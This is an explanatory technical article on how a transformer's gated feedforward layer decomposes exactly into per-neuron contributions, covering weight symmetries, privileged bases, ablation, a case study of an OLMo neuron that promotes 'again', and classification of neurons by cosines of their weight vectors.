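# Decomposing a transformer's gated feedforward layer into neurons whose outputs sum to the layer output

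## How a gated feedforward layer becomes a sum over neurons

A transformer language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each token that could come next. It alternates between attention layers, which carry information from one token position to another, and feedforward layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) reports that feedforward layers hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's predictions from its internal parts, so it needs some account of what these layers compute.

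A whole feedforward layer is hard to explain at once because its output is one vector that combines the effects of thousands of hidden units, or neurons. However, this output exactly equals a sum of vectors, one for each neuron, so a researcher can study what one neuron, or a few dozen, contributes to it. This holds for the gated layers in most current models and for the simpler layers in older ones. These contributions do not by themselves show how much the neurons affect the model's final answer, because later layers transform the output further.

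### The ungated layer and its keys and values

At every token position the model maintains a running vector, the residual stream. Each attention and feedforward layer reads from it and adds its own output to it. Writing r for the residual stream, one attention layer and the feedforward layer after it compute:

r_mid = r + Attention(norm(r))

r_new = r_mid + FF(norm(r_mid))

Here norm is a normalisation step that rescales the vector to a standard size. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and takes its dot product with the unembedding vector of each token in the vocabulary. These dot products, called logits, determine the next-token probabilities.

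From here on, x means the normalised residual stream that enters a feedforward layer, norm(r_mid). The older, ungated layer computes

FF(x) = W_out act(W_in x)

where act is a simple function that the layer applies to each hidden number separately. The original transformer used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. Without act the two matrices would multiply into one, as *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) notes, and the layer could apply only a single fixed linear map plus a constant. In the small version of GPT-2, x has 768 entries and the hidden vector has 3,072.

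A matrix times a vector is a sum of the matrix's columns, each multiplied by one entry of the vector. So the ungated layer is already a sum over neurons:

FF(x) = Σ_i act(k_i·x) v_i

where k_i is row i of W_in and v_i is column i of W_out. Geva and colleagues read this as a memory. The k_i are keys, the v_i are values, and the number act(k_i·x) measures how well the current text matches key i and so how much of value i the layer adds. Under ReLU that number is never negative. To test the idea they took 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, collected the 25 training passages that matched each key best, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one for every key. One key responded to passages ending in "substitutes", another to passages about television shows. The values fit the story less well. In the lower ten layers a value's top token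 almost never equalled the word that followed the key's best-matching passage. Higher up the agreement rose to 3.5%, far above chance (0.0004%) but still low.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) separates the fixed part of each term from the part that depends on the input. The dot products of v_i with all the unembedding vectors are fixed, and they form the vocabulary projection of v_i, a ranking of the tokens that v_i promotes or suppresses. Only the coefficient varies with the input. Annotators attached a concept to 55.1% of the top-ranked tokens in the Wikipedia model and 36.7% in GPT-2. They also did so for 22.7% and 16% of the tokens ranked by random vectors, so people find patterns in token lists whether or not a model put them there. When the tokens were ranked by the undivided layer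 outputs, annotators could label only 19.7% and 11.8% of them, excluding stopwords and punctuation, which is no better than random vectors. Annotators therefore found more concepts in the individual neurons' terms than in their sum.

### Adding a gate

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first half of the layer with a product of two projections:

FF(x) = W_out(act(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_in x))

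The sign ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication. Dauphin and colleagues introduced the gated linear unit, or GLU, in 2016, with a sigmoid as act. Shazeer tried other functions, including Swish, z/(1 + e^(−z)), which gives SwiGLU, and GELU, zΦ(z), which gives GeGLU. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both functions look like a smoothed ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative z.

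A gated layer has three matrices and an ungated layer has two, so Shazeer cut the gated layer's hidden width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the parameter count the same. On a fill-in-the-gap training task, the ReLU layer reached a held-out log-perplexity of 1.677 (lower is better), SwiGLU 1.636 and GeGLU 1.633. A bilinear version, which multiplies two linear projections with no activation function, reached 1.648, so the multiplication alone produced much of the gain. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

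Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) offer one explanation for why gating helps. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, they argue from a theory of very wide two-layer networks that gating makes training converge faster. In their experiments, it had little effect on the gap between training and test loss. SwiGLU has become the default feedforward block in large language models. Llama and OLMo use it, while Gemma uses GeGLU.

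### The identity

Number the hidden coordinates i = 1, …, n. A neuron is one such index together with three vectors, each as long as the residual stream:

- its gate vector g_i, row i of W_gate;
- its input vector u_i, row i of W_in (many papers call this matrix the up projection);
- its output vector o_i, column i of W_out (the down projection).

Entry i of W_gate x is the dot product g_i·x, the neuron's gate value. Entry i of W_in x is u_i·x, its input value. Because act and ⊙ both work entry by entry, entry i of the hidden vector depends on these two numbers and on nothing from any other neuron:

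a_i = act(g_i·x)(u_i·x)

This single number is the neuron's activation at the given token position. Multiplying the hidden vector by W_out then adds up the columns of W_out, each times its activation:

FF(x) = Σ_i a_i o_i = Σ_i act(g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i

The vector a_i o_i is the neuron's contribution. The derivation is exact. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, write each neuron's addition to the residual stream in this form and say they find it more intuitive than the matrix equation.

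The last step alone makes the output a sum, and it relies only on the linearity of W_out. Splitting the hidden vector into parts any other way would also give an exact sum. The split into neurons is special because each term can be computed from just x and that neuron's three vectors.

### An example with three neurons

Take a layer with Swish, two residual stream coordinates and three neurons, and let x = (2, 1).

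| Neuron | g | u | o | Gate value | Swish of gate value | Input value | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.762 | 1 | 1.762 | (1.762, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.731 | −2 | −1.462 | (0, −1.462) |
| 3 | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | −1 | −0.269 | 1 | −0.269 | (−0.269, −0.269) |

The neurons' contributions sum to (1.493, −1.731). Multiplying W_out by the hidden vector gives the same result. The hidden vector is (1.762, −1.462, −0.269) and the rows of W_out are (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), so the two dot products are 1.762 − 0.269 = 1.493 and −1.462 − 0.269 = −1.731.

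Neuron 2 has the output vector (0, 1), but it lowers the second coordinate because its input value is negative. Neuron 3 has a negative gate value, so a ReLU gate would have set its contribution to zero. Swish instead gives a small negative number, and the neuron subtracts about a quarter of its output vector.

### What the second reading vector changes

In the key-value picture, a neuron has one key, and the better the input matches it, the more of the value the neuron adds. A gated neuron multiplies two matches, one of which, u_i·x, can have any size and either sign. Its activation can therefore be strongly negative, and the layer then subtracts a multiple of the output vector. An ungated Swish neuron's activation can also be negative, but never below about −0.28. So projecting a gated neuron's output vector onto the vocabulary is not enough to tell which tokens the neuron promotes. When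 the activation is negative, the neuron suppresses the tokens that the projection ranks highest. A full interpretation has to distinguish the four combinations of signs for the gate and u_i·x.

The product also makes a neuron sensitive to conjunctions. The example's input is the sum of (2, 0) and (0, 1). Neuron 1's activation is Swish(2) × 0 = 0 on the first part alone and Swish(0) × 1 = 0 on the second alone, but 1.762 on the two together. Its whole contribution comes from the parts occurring together, so it can't be meaningfully divided between them.

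With a ReLU gate, neuron i contributes zero where g_i·x is negative and (g_i·x)(u_i·x) o_i where it is positive. The positive case is quadratic in x, so doubling x multiplies the contribution by four, whereas it would only double the contribution of an ungated ReLU neuron without a bias. The gated layer is therefore piecewise quadratic in x, while the ungated one is piecewise linear. A Swish gate behaves similarly but smoothly, and doubling x in the example multiplies neuron 1's contribution by about 4.46.

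Queiruga (2026), in *Divine Benevolence is an x^2*, proposes this quadratic term as one reason gating works well. A curve made of parabolas fits a smooth function better than one made of straight segments. For functions of one variable, he derives an error that falls as the inverse cube of the parameter count for gated layers and as the inverse square for ungated ones. Small networks trained on such a function matched both rates closely. The advantage was smaller on most of the higher-dimensional problems and absent on a dataset of California house prices. Queiruga acknowledges that the effect may not dominate in large models, where the functions to be learned may not be smooth enough. The quadratic form describes what one neuron computes whether or not it explains why gating works well.

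### What can change while every contribution stays the same

Different weights can give identical contributions. Any property that differs between such weights reflects only the layer's parameterization and has no effect on what the layer computes.

In the simplest case, flipping the signs of both u_i and o_i changes the sign of the activation and of the output vector, so their product is unchanged. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, rely on this symmetry when they classify neurons by the angles between their vectors. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) explains that the symmetry is specific to gated layers because the flip acts on the linear factor u_i·x, outside the nonlinear function. In an ungated neuron, the flip would have to pass through act, which would work only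 if act(−z) = −act(z), and this does not hold for ReLU, GELU or Swish. The sign of a gated neuron's activation is therefore a convention until one also fixes the sign of o_i.

The lengths of u_i and o_i are just as arbitrary, because multiplying u_i by a nonzero number c and dividing o_i by c leaves the contribution unchanged. With c = 10, neuron 1 in the example gets the input vector (0, 10) and the output vector (0.1, 0). Its activation rises to 17.62, but it still contributes (1.762, 0). *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) states this symmetry for the whole layer, with a separate factor for each neuron.

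So neither the length of an output vector nor the size of an activation measures a neuron's strength on its own. Ranking a layer's neurons by either one depends on the arbitrary scale each neuron happened to get in training. The length of the contribution, |a_i| times the length of o_i, does not depend on that scale, and Geva and colleagues used it in 2022 to identify each layer's dominant terms. A single neuron's activations can still be compared across texts, since the same scaling factor c applies to all of them.

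Gradients can mislead in the same way. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, proves that reciprocal rescaling can produce any ranking of components by the size of their parameter gradients, as long as those gradients are nonzero. The result covers the input and output weights of SwiGLU neurons. Kim also demonstrates the problem with attention heads, which have a similar symmetry. Two versions of one text classifier made identical predictions, but ranking their heads by gradient size led to pruning different ones, and the pruned versions scored 50.92% and 94.84%. Attribution scores use gradients to estimate how much a neuron's activation affects a chosen output. The usual score multiplies the activation by the gradient of the output with respect to that activation. Rescaling does not change this product, because it multiplies the activation by c and divides the gradient by c.

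The gate vector cannot be rescaled in this way. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) points out that because Swish(cz) is not c times Swish(z), no rescaling elsewhere in the layer can compensate for a longer gate vector. For example, multiplying neuron 3's gate vector by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 shrinks its contribution from −0.269 in each coordinate to about −0.00005. A long gate vector makes Swish behave almost like ReLU, while a short one keeps it in the gently curved region near zero. The length and sign of g_i are therefore real properties of the neuron.

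Finally, the layer's output is a sum over neurons, so their order doesn't affect it and a neuron's index is arbitrary. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) proves that applying the same permutation to the rows of W_gate and W_in and the columns of W_out leaves the layer unchanged.

### Why one cannot rotate the neurons

Scaling and reordering keep the neurons separate, but rotating the hidden coordinates would replace each neuron with a mixture of many. If such a rotation could be made without changing the layer's output, neurons would be an arbitrary choice of axes, and there would be little reason to study them individually.

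*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard argument that a purely linear network can produce the same output after its hidden vector is rotated. If the network multiplies by one matrix and then another, one can rotate the vector between them and build the reverse rotation into the second matrix. An elementwise nonlinearity breaks this equivalence. In a gated layer, the elementwise product breaks it even without Swish.

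The first two neurons of the example show this. After Swish, their gate side is p = (1.762, 0.731), and their input side is q = (1, −2). The element-wise product is (1.762, −1.462). Rotating p and q by 45 degrees gives (0.729, 1.763) and (2.121, −0.707). Their product is (1.546, −1.246), and rotating it back by 45 degrees gives (0.212, −1.974). This hidden vector differs from the original product, and the layer would produce a different output.

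Suppose any invertible matrices M and N are applied to the two sides, and an invertible matrix L undoes their effect, so that L(Mp ⊙ Nq) = p ⊙ q for all p and q. Let p be 1 in coordinate i and 0 elsewhere, and let q be 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. If i and j differ, p ⊙ q is zero, so column i of M and column j of N cannot both be nonzero in the same position. If i and j are equal, the product is nonzero, so the two columns must both be nonzero in at least one position. With n neurons and n positions, both conditions hold only if each column has exactly one nonzero entry, in matching places for M and N. Such matrices only reorder and rescale. Swish rules out rescaling on the gate side, which leaves the symmetries of the previous section.

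Such a set of axes is usually called a privileged basis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls a basis privileged when something in the architecture makes its directions special. The hidden layer of a feedforward block has a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, because one can rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or adds to it to compensate. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) does this to align separately trained models. A single neuron is therefore at least a reasonable candidate for interpretation, while a single coordinate of the residual stream is a poor one.

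A neuron is only a candidate for a meaningful unit. A privileged basis encourages meaningful features to line up with neurons, but *Toy Models of Superposition* stresses that they often do not. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. One common response is to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that re-expresses a model's internal vectors as a few active features from a large dictionary. Experiments on image networks also give mixed results. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), inserting a random rotation into a trained network lowered its accuracy, and retraining could not fully restore it, so the particular axes did matter. But networks trained from different starting points ended up with neurons that did not match one another.

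### Biases, normalisation and experts

The formula leaves out biases and normalisation parameters, which real models may have. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) omit them to keep the description simple, and mention that some models, including OLMo, have neither. When a model does have them, they are fairly easy to include in the sum.

With biases the layer becomes

FF(x) = b_out + Σ_i act(g_i·x + b_gate,i)(u_i·x + b_in,i) o_i

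Each neuron has its own gate and input biases, which shift its gate and input values. The output bias is not part of any neuron, so an exact decomposition must include it as a separate constant term. The symmetries still hold if the input bias changes along with the input vector, so a sign flip must also flip the sign of b_in,i.

Normalisation is usually RMSNorm, which divides the residual stream r by the root mean square of its entries, rms(r), and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γ. Since g_i·(γ ⊙ r) equals (γ ⊙ g_i)·r, one can multiply the gate and input vectors by the gains once, coordinate by coordinate, and then work with r/rms(r). This changes the directions of g_i and u_i but not the neurons' contributions, so anyone who measures angles between these vectors and a neuron's output vector should state which version they used. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of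 the entries and adds a learned shift, which acts as an additional bias on the gate and input values.

The division by rms(r) is harder to move because it depends on the whole residual stream. With unit gains and a stream of (2, 1), the root mean square is 1.581, and neuron 1, whose gate vector picks out the first coordinate, has a gate value of 1.265. If an earlier layer raises the second coordinate to 3, the gate value falls to 0.784, even though the first coordinate is still 2. Everything in the stream therefore affects every neuron's gate and input values a little, including parts at right angles to the neuron's vectors. The sum over neurons is still exact for a fixed x. The coupling matters only for questions about how a contribution would change if the stream were different.

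If a model also normalises the layer's output before adding it to the stream, it divides every neuron's contribution by another shared number, which depends on all the contributions.

In a mixture-of-experts model the layer consists of many smaller feedforward layers, the experts. A router picks a few experts for each token and gives each a routing weight. The output is the sum of the chosen experts' outputs, each times its weight, so the sum over neurons has one more factor:

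FF(x) = Σ_e w_e(x) Σ_i a_(e,i) o_(e,i)

where w_e(x) is the routing weight of expert e. If the three-neuron layer above were an expert with a routing weight of 0.3, neuron 1 would contribute (0.528, 0) where it now contributes (1.762, 0). Neurons in experts that the router did not choose contribute nothing. The routing weight itself depends on x, so the three vectors of a neuron no longer suffice to compute its contribution. One also needs the router.

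### Ablation, and where the addition stops

Researchers test whether a neuron matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation with another value and measuring how the model's output changes. Because the layer output is a sum over neurons, the immediate effect of setting neuron i's activation to zero is to remove exactly a_i o_i from the layer output. In the example, zeroing neuron 2 changes the layer output from (1.493, −1.731) to (1.493, −0.269).

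Mean ablation replaces the neuron's activation a_i with its average ā_i over some body of text, which changes the layer output by (ā_i − a_i) o_i. If neuron 2 had an average activation of −1, mean ablation would give (1.493, −1.269). Zeroing a neuron removes everything it adds, including any constant amount it adds on nearly every text, which later layers may have come to depend on. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what is specific to the current text. For gated neurons the two methods can give similar results, because positive and negative activations may cancel and leave an average close to zero. A neuron with an average of zero can still have large activations on almost every token.

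This decomposition is exact at one layer and one token position. The residual stream carries each neuron's contribution forward, but later layers take the stream as input and are nonlinear, so they can alter the neuron's effect on the final logits. If later layers did nothing, each neuron would change the logits by its activation times the vocabulary projection of its output vector, up to the last normalisation.

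Suppose a neuron in a later layer has the gate vector (1, 0) and the input vector (0, 1). For simplicity, assume that it has a ReLU gate, that there is no normalisation, and that its input consists only of what neurons 1 and 2 added. Its activation is 1.762 × (−1.462) = −2.576. Zeroing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 reduces that activation to zero, so each ablation appears to account for the full magnitude of 2.576. The two effects add up to 5.152, twice the actual magnitude. Separate ablations can also understate the combined effect. When two neurons can each do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both changes a lot.

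This is the main obstacle to finding a circuit, which is a small set of model parts, with the links between them, that accounts for a behaviour. Ranking neurons by their separate ablation effects or attribution scores can suggest which ones to include, but only an experiment on all the neurons in the set together can establish whether the set accounts for the behaviour.

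## One neuron examined through the signs of its gate and input values

Because the layer output is a sum over neurons, a researcher can take one neuron's term, find the texts where it is large and see what it adds to the residual stream there. *GLUScope*, by Gerstner and Schütze, does this for neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B-0424, an open language model with SwiGLU layers and public training text. The label means neuron 9634 of layer 31, which is the last of the model's 32 layers because numbering starts at zero. The neuron's output vector points in nearly the same direction as the unembedding vectors of "again" and a few similar tokens. A positive activation therefore makes "again" more likely as the next token, and a negative one makes it less likely. The vocabulary projection is a better guide to the neuron's effect here than it would be in an earlier layer, because only the final normalisation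 comes between the neuron's contribution and the unembedding.

### Four sign combinations

A gated neuron's gate value and input value can each be positive or negative, which gives four cases. Swish keeps the sign of the gate value, and its output is multiplied by the input value, so the activation is positive only when the gate and input values have the same sign.

| Gate value | Input value | Swish of gate value | Activation | Effect on the residual stream |
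|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, no upper limit | Positive | Adds the output vector |
| Positive | Negative | Positive, no upper limit | Negative | Subtracts the output vector |
| Negative | Positive | Between −0.28 and 0 | Negative | Subtracts the output vector, usually weakly |
| Negative | Negative | Between −0.28 and 0 | Positive | Adds the output vector, usually weakly |

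The gate value is negative in the last two rows, so a ReLU gate would output zero. With Swish, the neuron contributes most in these rows when the gate value is only slightly negative, because Swish reaches its minimum at a gate value of about −1.28 and rises back towards zero below that. If the input value is −4, a gate value of −1 gives an activation of 1.08, −3 gives 0.57 and −6 gives 0.06. A gate value of +1 gives −2.92. GELU has the same shape with a shallower dip, to about −0.17.

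The first and last rows both add the output vector, but in opposite circumstances. A tool that sorts texts by activation alone mixes the two, and cases with a positive gate value tend to fill the top of the list because their activations can be much larger. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda published in 2022, lists each neuron's top activations in this way.

### How GLUScope collects its examples

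Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo on a random sample of its training data, Dolma. The sample contains 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens each, with a little over 20 million tokens in all. For every neuron, they counted how often each sign combination occurred. Within each combination, they recorded the average and extremes of four numbers: the gate value, Swish of the gate value, the input value and the activation. For each number in each combination, they also kept the 16 different texts with the strongest values, which gives up to 256 examples per neuron.

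The run took about five days on one A100 GPU. The website shows only a few of the model's 352,256 neurons, since nobody could read a page for each, but the dataset covers all of them. Anyone can generate a page for another neuron within a minute, without rerunning the model on the whole sample.

### What the weights suggest and what the texts show

In GLUScope's sign convention, the neuron's gate and input vectors both point roughly away from "again". The cosine similarity between them is 0.72, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means opposite directions. The gate vector's similarity to the output vector is −0.72, and the input vector's is −0.85. A negative gate or input value is therefore a sign that the residual stream already leans towards "again".

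Because the gate and input vectors are so similar, Gerstner and Schütze expected the two values to have the same sign most of the time, making the activation mostly positive. A cosine of 0.72 corresponds to an angle of 44 degrees, so if the residual stream pointed in every direction equally often, the signs would differ in 44/180 of cases, or about 25%. But the gate value was positive and the input value negative in 67.7% of cases, so the stream evidently points in some directions more often than others. A constant component in the stream that raises the gate value and lowers the input value would produce this result, though it can't be inferred from the weights alone.

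In this most common combination, the neuron subtracts the "again" direction. The strongest activation, −5.12, comes just before "Meanwhile", and in the other top examples the next token is usually an adverb such as "instead" or "later". In a 2025 paper on the same neuron, Gerstner and Schütze suggested that it may suppress "again" so that the model predicts one of these adverbs rather than the fairly similar "again". That is plausible for the top examples, but this combination occurs on two-thirds of all tokens, and most of those are not followed by such adverbs, so the explanation can't cover most cases. Perhaps the neuron makes "again" slightly less likely by default, which would make sense because "again" is rarely the right token.

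When both values are positive, the neuron adds the "again" direction, and the examples look random. The largest activation, 3.48, falls on "door" in a text that continues with "often", and the next largest falls on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". Gerstner and Schütze guessed that the neuron may be correcting errors in these cases. A model represents more concepts than its residual stream has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and an unrelated concept can accidentally push the stream away from "again". They did not test this explanation. They also found no pattern when the gate value is negative and the input value is positive. These two combinations make up the remaining 15% of cases.

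The gate and input values are both negative in 17.34% of cases. This is the only sign combination whose top examples clearly concern "again", which is often the actual next token or at least a plausible one, as after "once".

### How a negative Swish value promotes "again"

After "once", the residual stream already leans towards "again". The gate and input vectors both point away from "again", so both dot products are negative. Suppose, for illustration, that the gate value is −1 and the input value is −4. Then the activation is

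Swish(−1) × (−4) = −0.269 × (−4) = 1.076

and the neuron adds 1.076 times its output vector, which raises the logit of "again". According to Gerstner and Schütze, "again" already ranks high before the neuron acts in these cases, but another token might still win, and the neuron makes that less likely.

The largest activation recorded for this combination was 1.58. Since Swish never goes below about −0.2785, the input value at that token must have been −5.67 or lower. With the gate nearly closed, an activation of this size requires a strongly negative input value. Even so, 1.58 is less than half of the 3.48 that the neuron reached on "door". A list of the neuron's highest activations would have shown the random-looking examples and left out the ones that make sense.

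The 2025 paper describes the neuron with the signs of its input and output vectors flipped, which does not change its contributions. The two descriptions compare as follows for the made-up values above.

| | *GLUScope* (2026) | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Gate vector | Away from "again" | Away from "again" |
| Input vector | Away from "again" | Towards "again" |
| Output vector | Towards "again" | Away from "again" |
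| Gate value | −1 | −1 |
| Swish of gate value | −0.269 | −0.269 |
| Input value | −4 | 4 |
| Activation | 1.076 | −1.076 |
| Effect on "again" | Promotes it | Promotes it |

This is why the 2025 paper attributes the boost after "once" to a weak negative activation, while *GLUScope* attributes it to a positive one. The extremes swap in the same way. The 2025 paper gives 5.12 before "Meanwhile" and −3.48 on "door".

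Flipping both vectors leaves the cosine between them at −0.85, so Gerstner and Schütze class this as a depletion neuron, which weakens the direction it detects. After "once", however, it strengthens "again", because the negative Swish value switches the sign. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) note that a gated neuron's response to a change along its input vector depends on the gate, whose value is negative on average when the gate is usually closed. The sign read off the weights can then differ from the sign of the neuron's effect on real text.

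### How far sixteen examples go

Both values are negative at 17.34% of the 20 million tokens, or about 3.5 million positions, and "again" is the next word at only a small fraction of them. The interpretation of this case is based on the few strongest examples, so it describes the neuron at its most active and doesn't show what the neuron does at a typical position where both values are negative.

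Gerstner and Schütze also picked this neuron because they expected it to be easy to interpret. They searched only the 1,729 of the 352,256 neurons (about 0.5%) whose output vectors single out a small set of tokens. From the depletion neurons in that group, they chose the one whose alignment with a few tokens stood out most. They concede that one could accuse them of cherry-picking, and that their interpretations may not carry over to polysemantic neurons or to earlier layers.

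They also didn't ablate the neuron. A direct test would set its negative gate values to zero, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the probability of "again" falls after "once". The drop might be large, or tiny if other neurons in the layer promote "again" more strongly. Until someone runs that test, the examples show that the neuron promotes "again" after "once", but not that the model depends on it to predict the word.

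### Whether Swish is really just a smooth ReLU

Many interpretability researchers have treated GELU and Swish as smooth versions of ReLU and ignored what happens at negative values. Gurnee and colleagues stated this assumption in 2023 and said they would be excited to see case studies of mechanisms that depend on negative values. Gerstner and Schütze present neuron 31.9634 as such a case, to their knowledge the first, and conclude that negative Swish values can play a crucial role in how transformers function. The neuron does show that the assumption can lead to a wrong reading, since its most interpretable behaviour would not exist under a ReLU gate. But "crucial" is stronger than their evidence supports, because the neuron provides little evidence of how much a model's predictions depend on such behaviour.

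In *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax*, Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025) made the kind of intervention missing here, but on other neurons. In each layer, they selected about 1% of the neurons, those whose gate values over many tokens were distributed least like a bell curve. They then set these neurons' gate values to zero whenever they were negative. This makes the activation function flat for negative values, as in ReLU, and leaves it as Swish for positive ones.

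Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, doubled in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B when Kong and colleagues altered the most unusual 2% of neurons, and in Qwen3 8B when they altered the most unusual 5%. Altering the same number of random neurons did far less harm. To match the harm from the most unusual 1%, they had to alter roughly the most bell-shaped 20% of neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral. Even then, the two interventions harmed different abilities. The models became much worse at preferring a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one only when the unusual neurons were altered.

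Kong and colleagues also propose a mechanism by which a neuron can separate two similar inputs even if both give negative gate values. Swish makes this possible because it maps a very negative gate value to almost zero and a slightly negative one to something noticeably below zero. In Pythia 1.4B, an ungated GELU model, one neuron separated words such as "for" and "the", mostly by giving both members of a pair negative values of different sizes. This happens less often in Llama, but the intervention did more harm to grammar in the layers where it is more common.

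This is much stronger evidence against ignoring negative values than a single neuron could provide. However, it doesn't confirm the account of "again", because the harm came mostly from early layers and involved grammar, whereas neuron 31.9634 is in the last layer and promotes a particular word. The random controls also suggest that treating Swish as ReLU does little harm for most neurons, taken a few at a time, but a researcher can't tell in advance which neurons are the exceptions.

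### Suppressing large positive gate values

For positive gate values, Swish and ReLU both keep growing as the gate value increases. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, tested whether models depend on this growth. They trained small SwiGLU language models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, then changed the gate function for gate values above about 0.88, without retraining. One version set Swish to zero above this threshold, another held it at its threshold value of about 0.62, and a third let it fade smoothly.

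| Change above the threshold | Rise in loss, 9M model | Rise in loss, 30M model |
|---|---|---|
| Hold at 0.62 | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Fade smoothly | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Set to zero | 0.403 | 0.960 |

The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct token, so a rise of 0.960 multiplies perplexity by about 2.6. Only 2.7% of gate values in the smaller model and 5.0% in the larger one exceeded the threshold, but they accounted for 49% and 55% of the summed squares of all activations, so the harm from removing them is expected. Holding Swish at 0.62 is more informative, because it leaves every gate open and removes only the differences between fairly large and very large gate values. The loss still rose, so the models' predictions depended on the size of the gate value as well as its sign.

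Ge and colleagues then trained models from the start with a different gate function, which rises to a peak and falls back towards zero. Their loss was within about 0.1% of the SwiGLU models' loss, slightly better at 9 million parameters and slightly worse at 30 million. A gated layer can therefore work without the large positive values if it is trained without them, even though removing them from a trained SwiGLU model makes it worse. Kong and colleagues also removed negative values from models already trained with them, so their experiment doesn't show whether a model trained without those values would need them. It is unknown whether Ge and colleagues' result holds at the size of OLMo-7B. Their larger model has less than half a percent as many parameters, and all three changes hurt it more than the smaller one.

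## Classifying every neuron by comparing its three weight vectors

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the three weight vectors of every feedforward neuron in 12 models with up to 9 billion parameters, to see how the direction a neuron writes to the residual stream relates to the directions it reads from the stream. The comparison took less than a minute per model. GLUScope took five days of computing to collect example texts for a single model, and a person still has to read those texts one neuron at a time.

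### Three cosines and six classes

A neuron reads from the residual stream through its gate vector g and input vector u, and writes to it along its output vector o. Comparing these vectors in pairs gives three cosine similarities: cos(u, o), cos(g, o) and cos(g, u). These don't depend on the vectors' lengths, so the arbitrary scaling of u and o doesn't affect them.

Flipping the signs of both u and o leaves the neuron's contributions and cos(u, o) unchanged but reverses the signs of cos(g, o) and cos(g, u). The sign of cos(g, o) is therefore informative only in combination with the sign of cos(g, u), because the flip preserves their product.

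Gerstner and Schütze classify neurons by the signed value of cos(u, o) and the absolute value of cos(g, o). They count a cosine as clearly different from zero if its absolute value exceeds 0.5, meaning the two vectors are within 60 degrees of pointing in the same or opposite directions. This gives six classes. In the made-up examples below, the first coordinate of the stream stands for the prediction "review", the second for the expectation that a verb comes next, and the third for something unrelated.

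| Class | cos(u, o) | Size of cos(g, o) | g | u | o | Contribution at x = (2, 1, 0) | Contribution at x = (2, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Above 0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (3.52, 0, 0) | (3.52, 0, 0) |
| Conditional enrichment | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1.46, 0, 0) | (−0.54, 0, 0) |
| Depletion | Below −0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−3.52, 0, 0) | (−3.52, 0, 0) |
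| Conditional depletion | Below −0.5 | Below 0.5 | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (−1, 0, 0) | (−1.46, 0, 0) | (0.54, 0, 0) |
| Proportional change | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Above 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1.76, 0, 0) | (−1.76, 0, 0) |
| Orthogonal output | Between −0.5 and 0.5 | Below 0.5 | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1.76) | (0, 0, −1.76) |

The enrichment neuron reads "review" through both vectors and writes more of it. The depletion neuron reads the same direction and writes its opposite.

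In the two conditional classes, the gate responds to something else, here the expectation of a verb. While the gate is open, the conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the stream's component along the "review" direction, whether that component is positive or negative. At x = (−2, 1, 0) it adds −1.46, pushing the stream further from "review". When the second coordinate is negative, Swish gives a small negative number, so the neuron weakens the component instead, which is why the last column shows −0.54. The conditional depletion neuron behaves the same way with the opposite sign.

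The proportional change neuron writes along its gate vector. The presence of "review" opens the gate, and the second coordinate then determines how much "review" the neuron adds or subtracts. The orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction it doesn't read. Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in the other five classes input manipulators, because these neurons change the amount of something they read.

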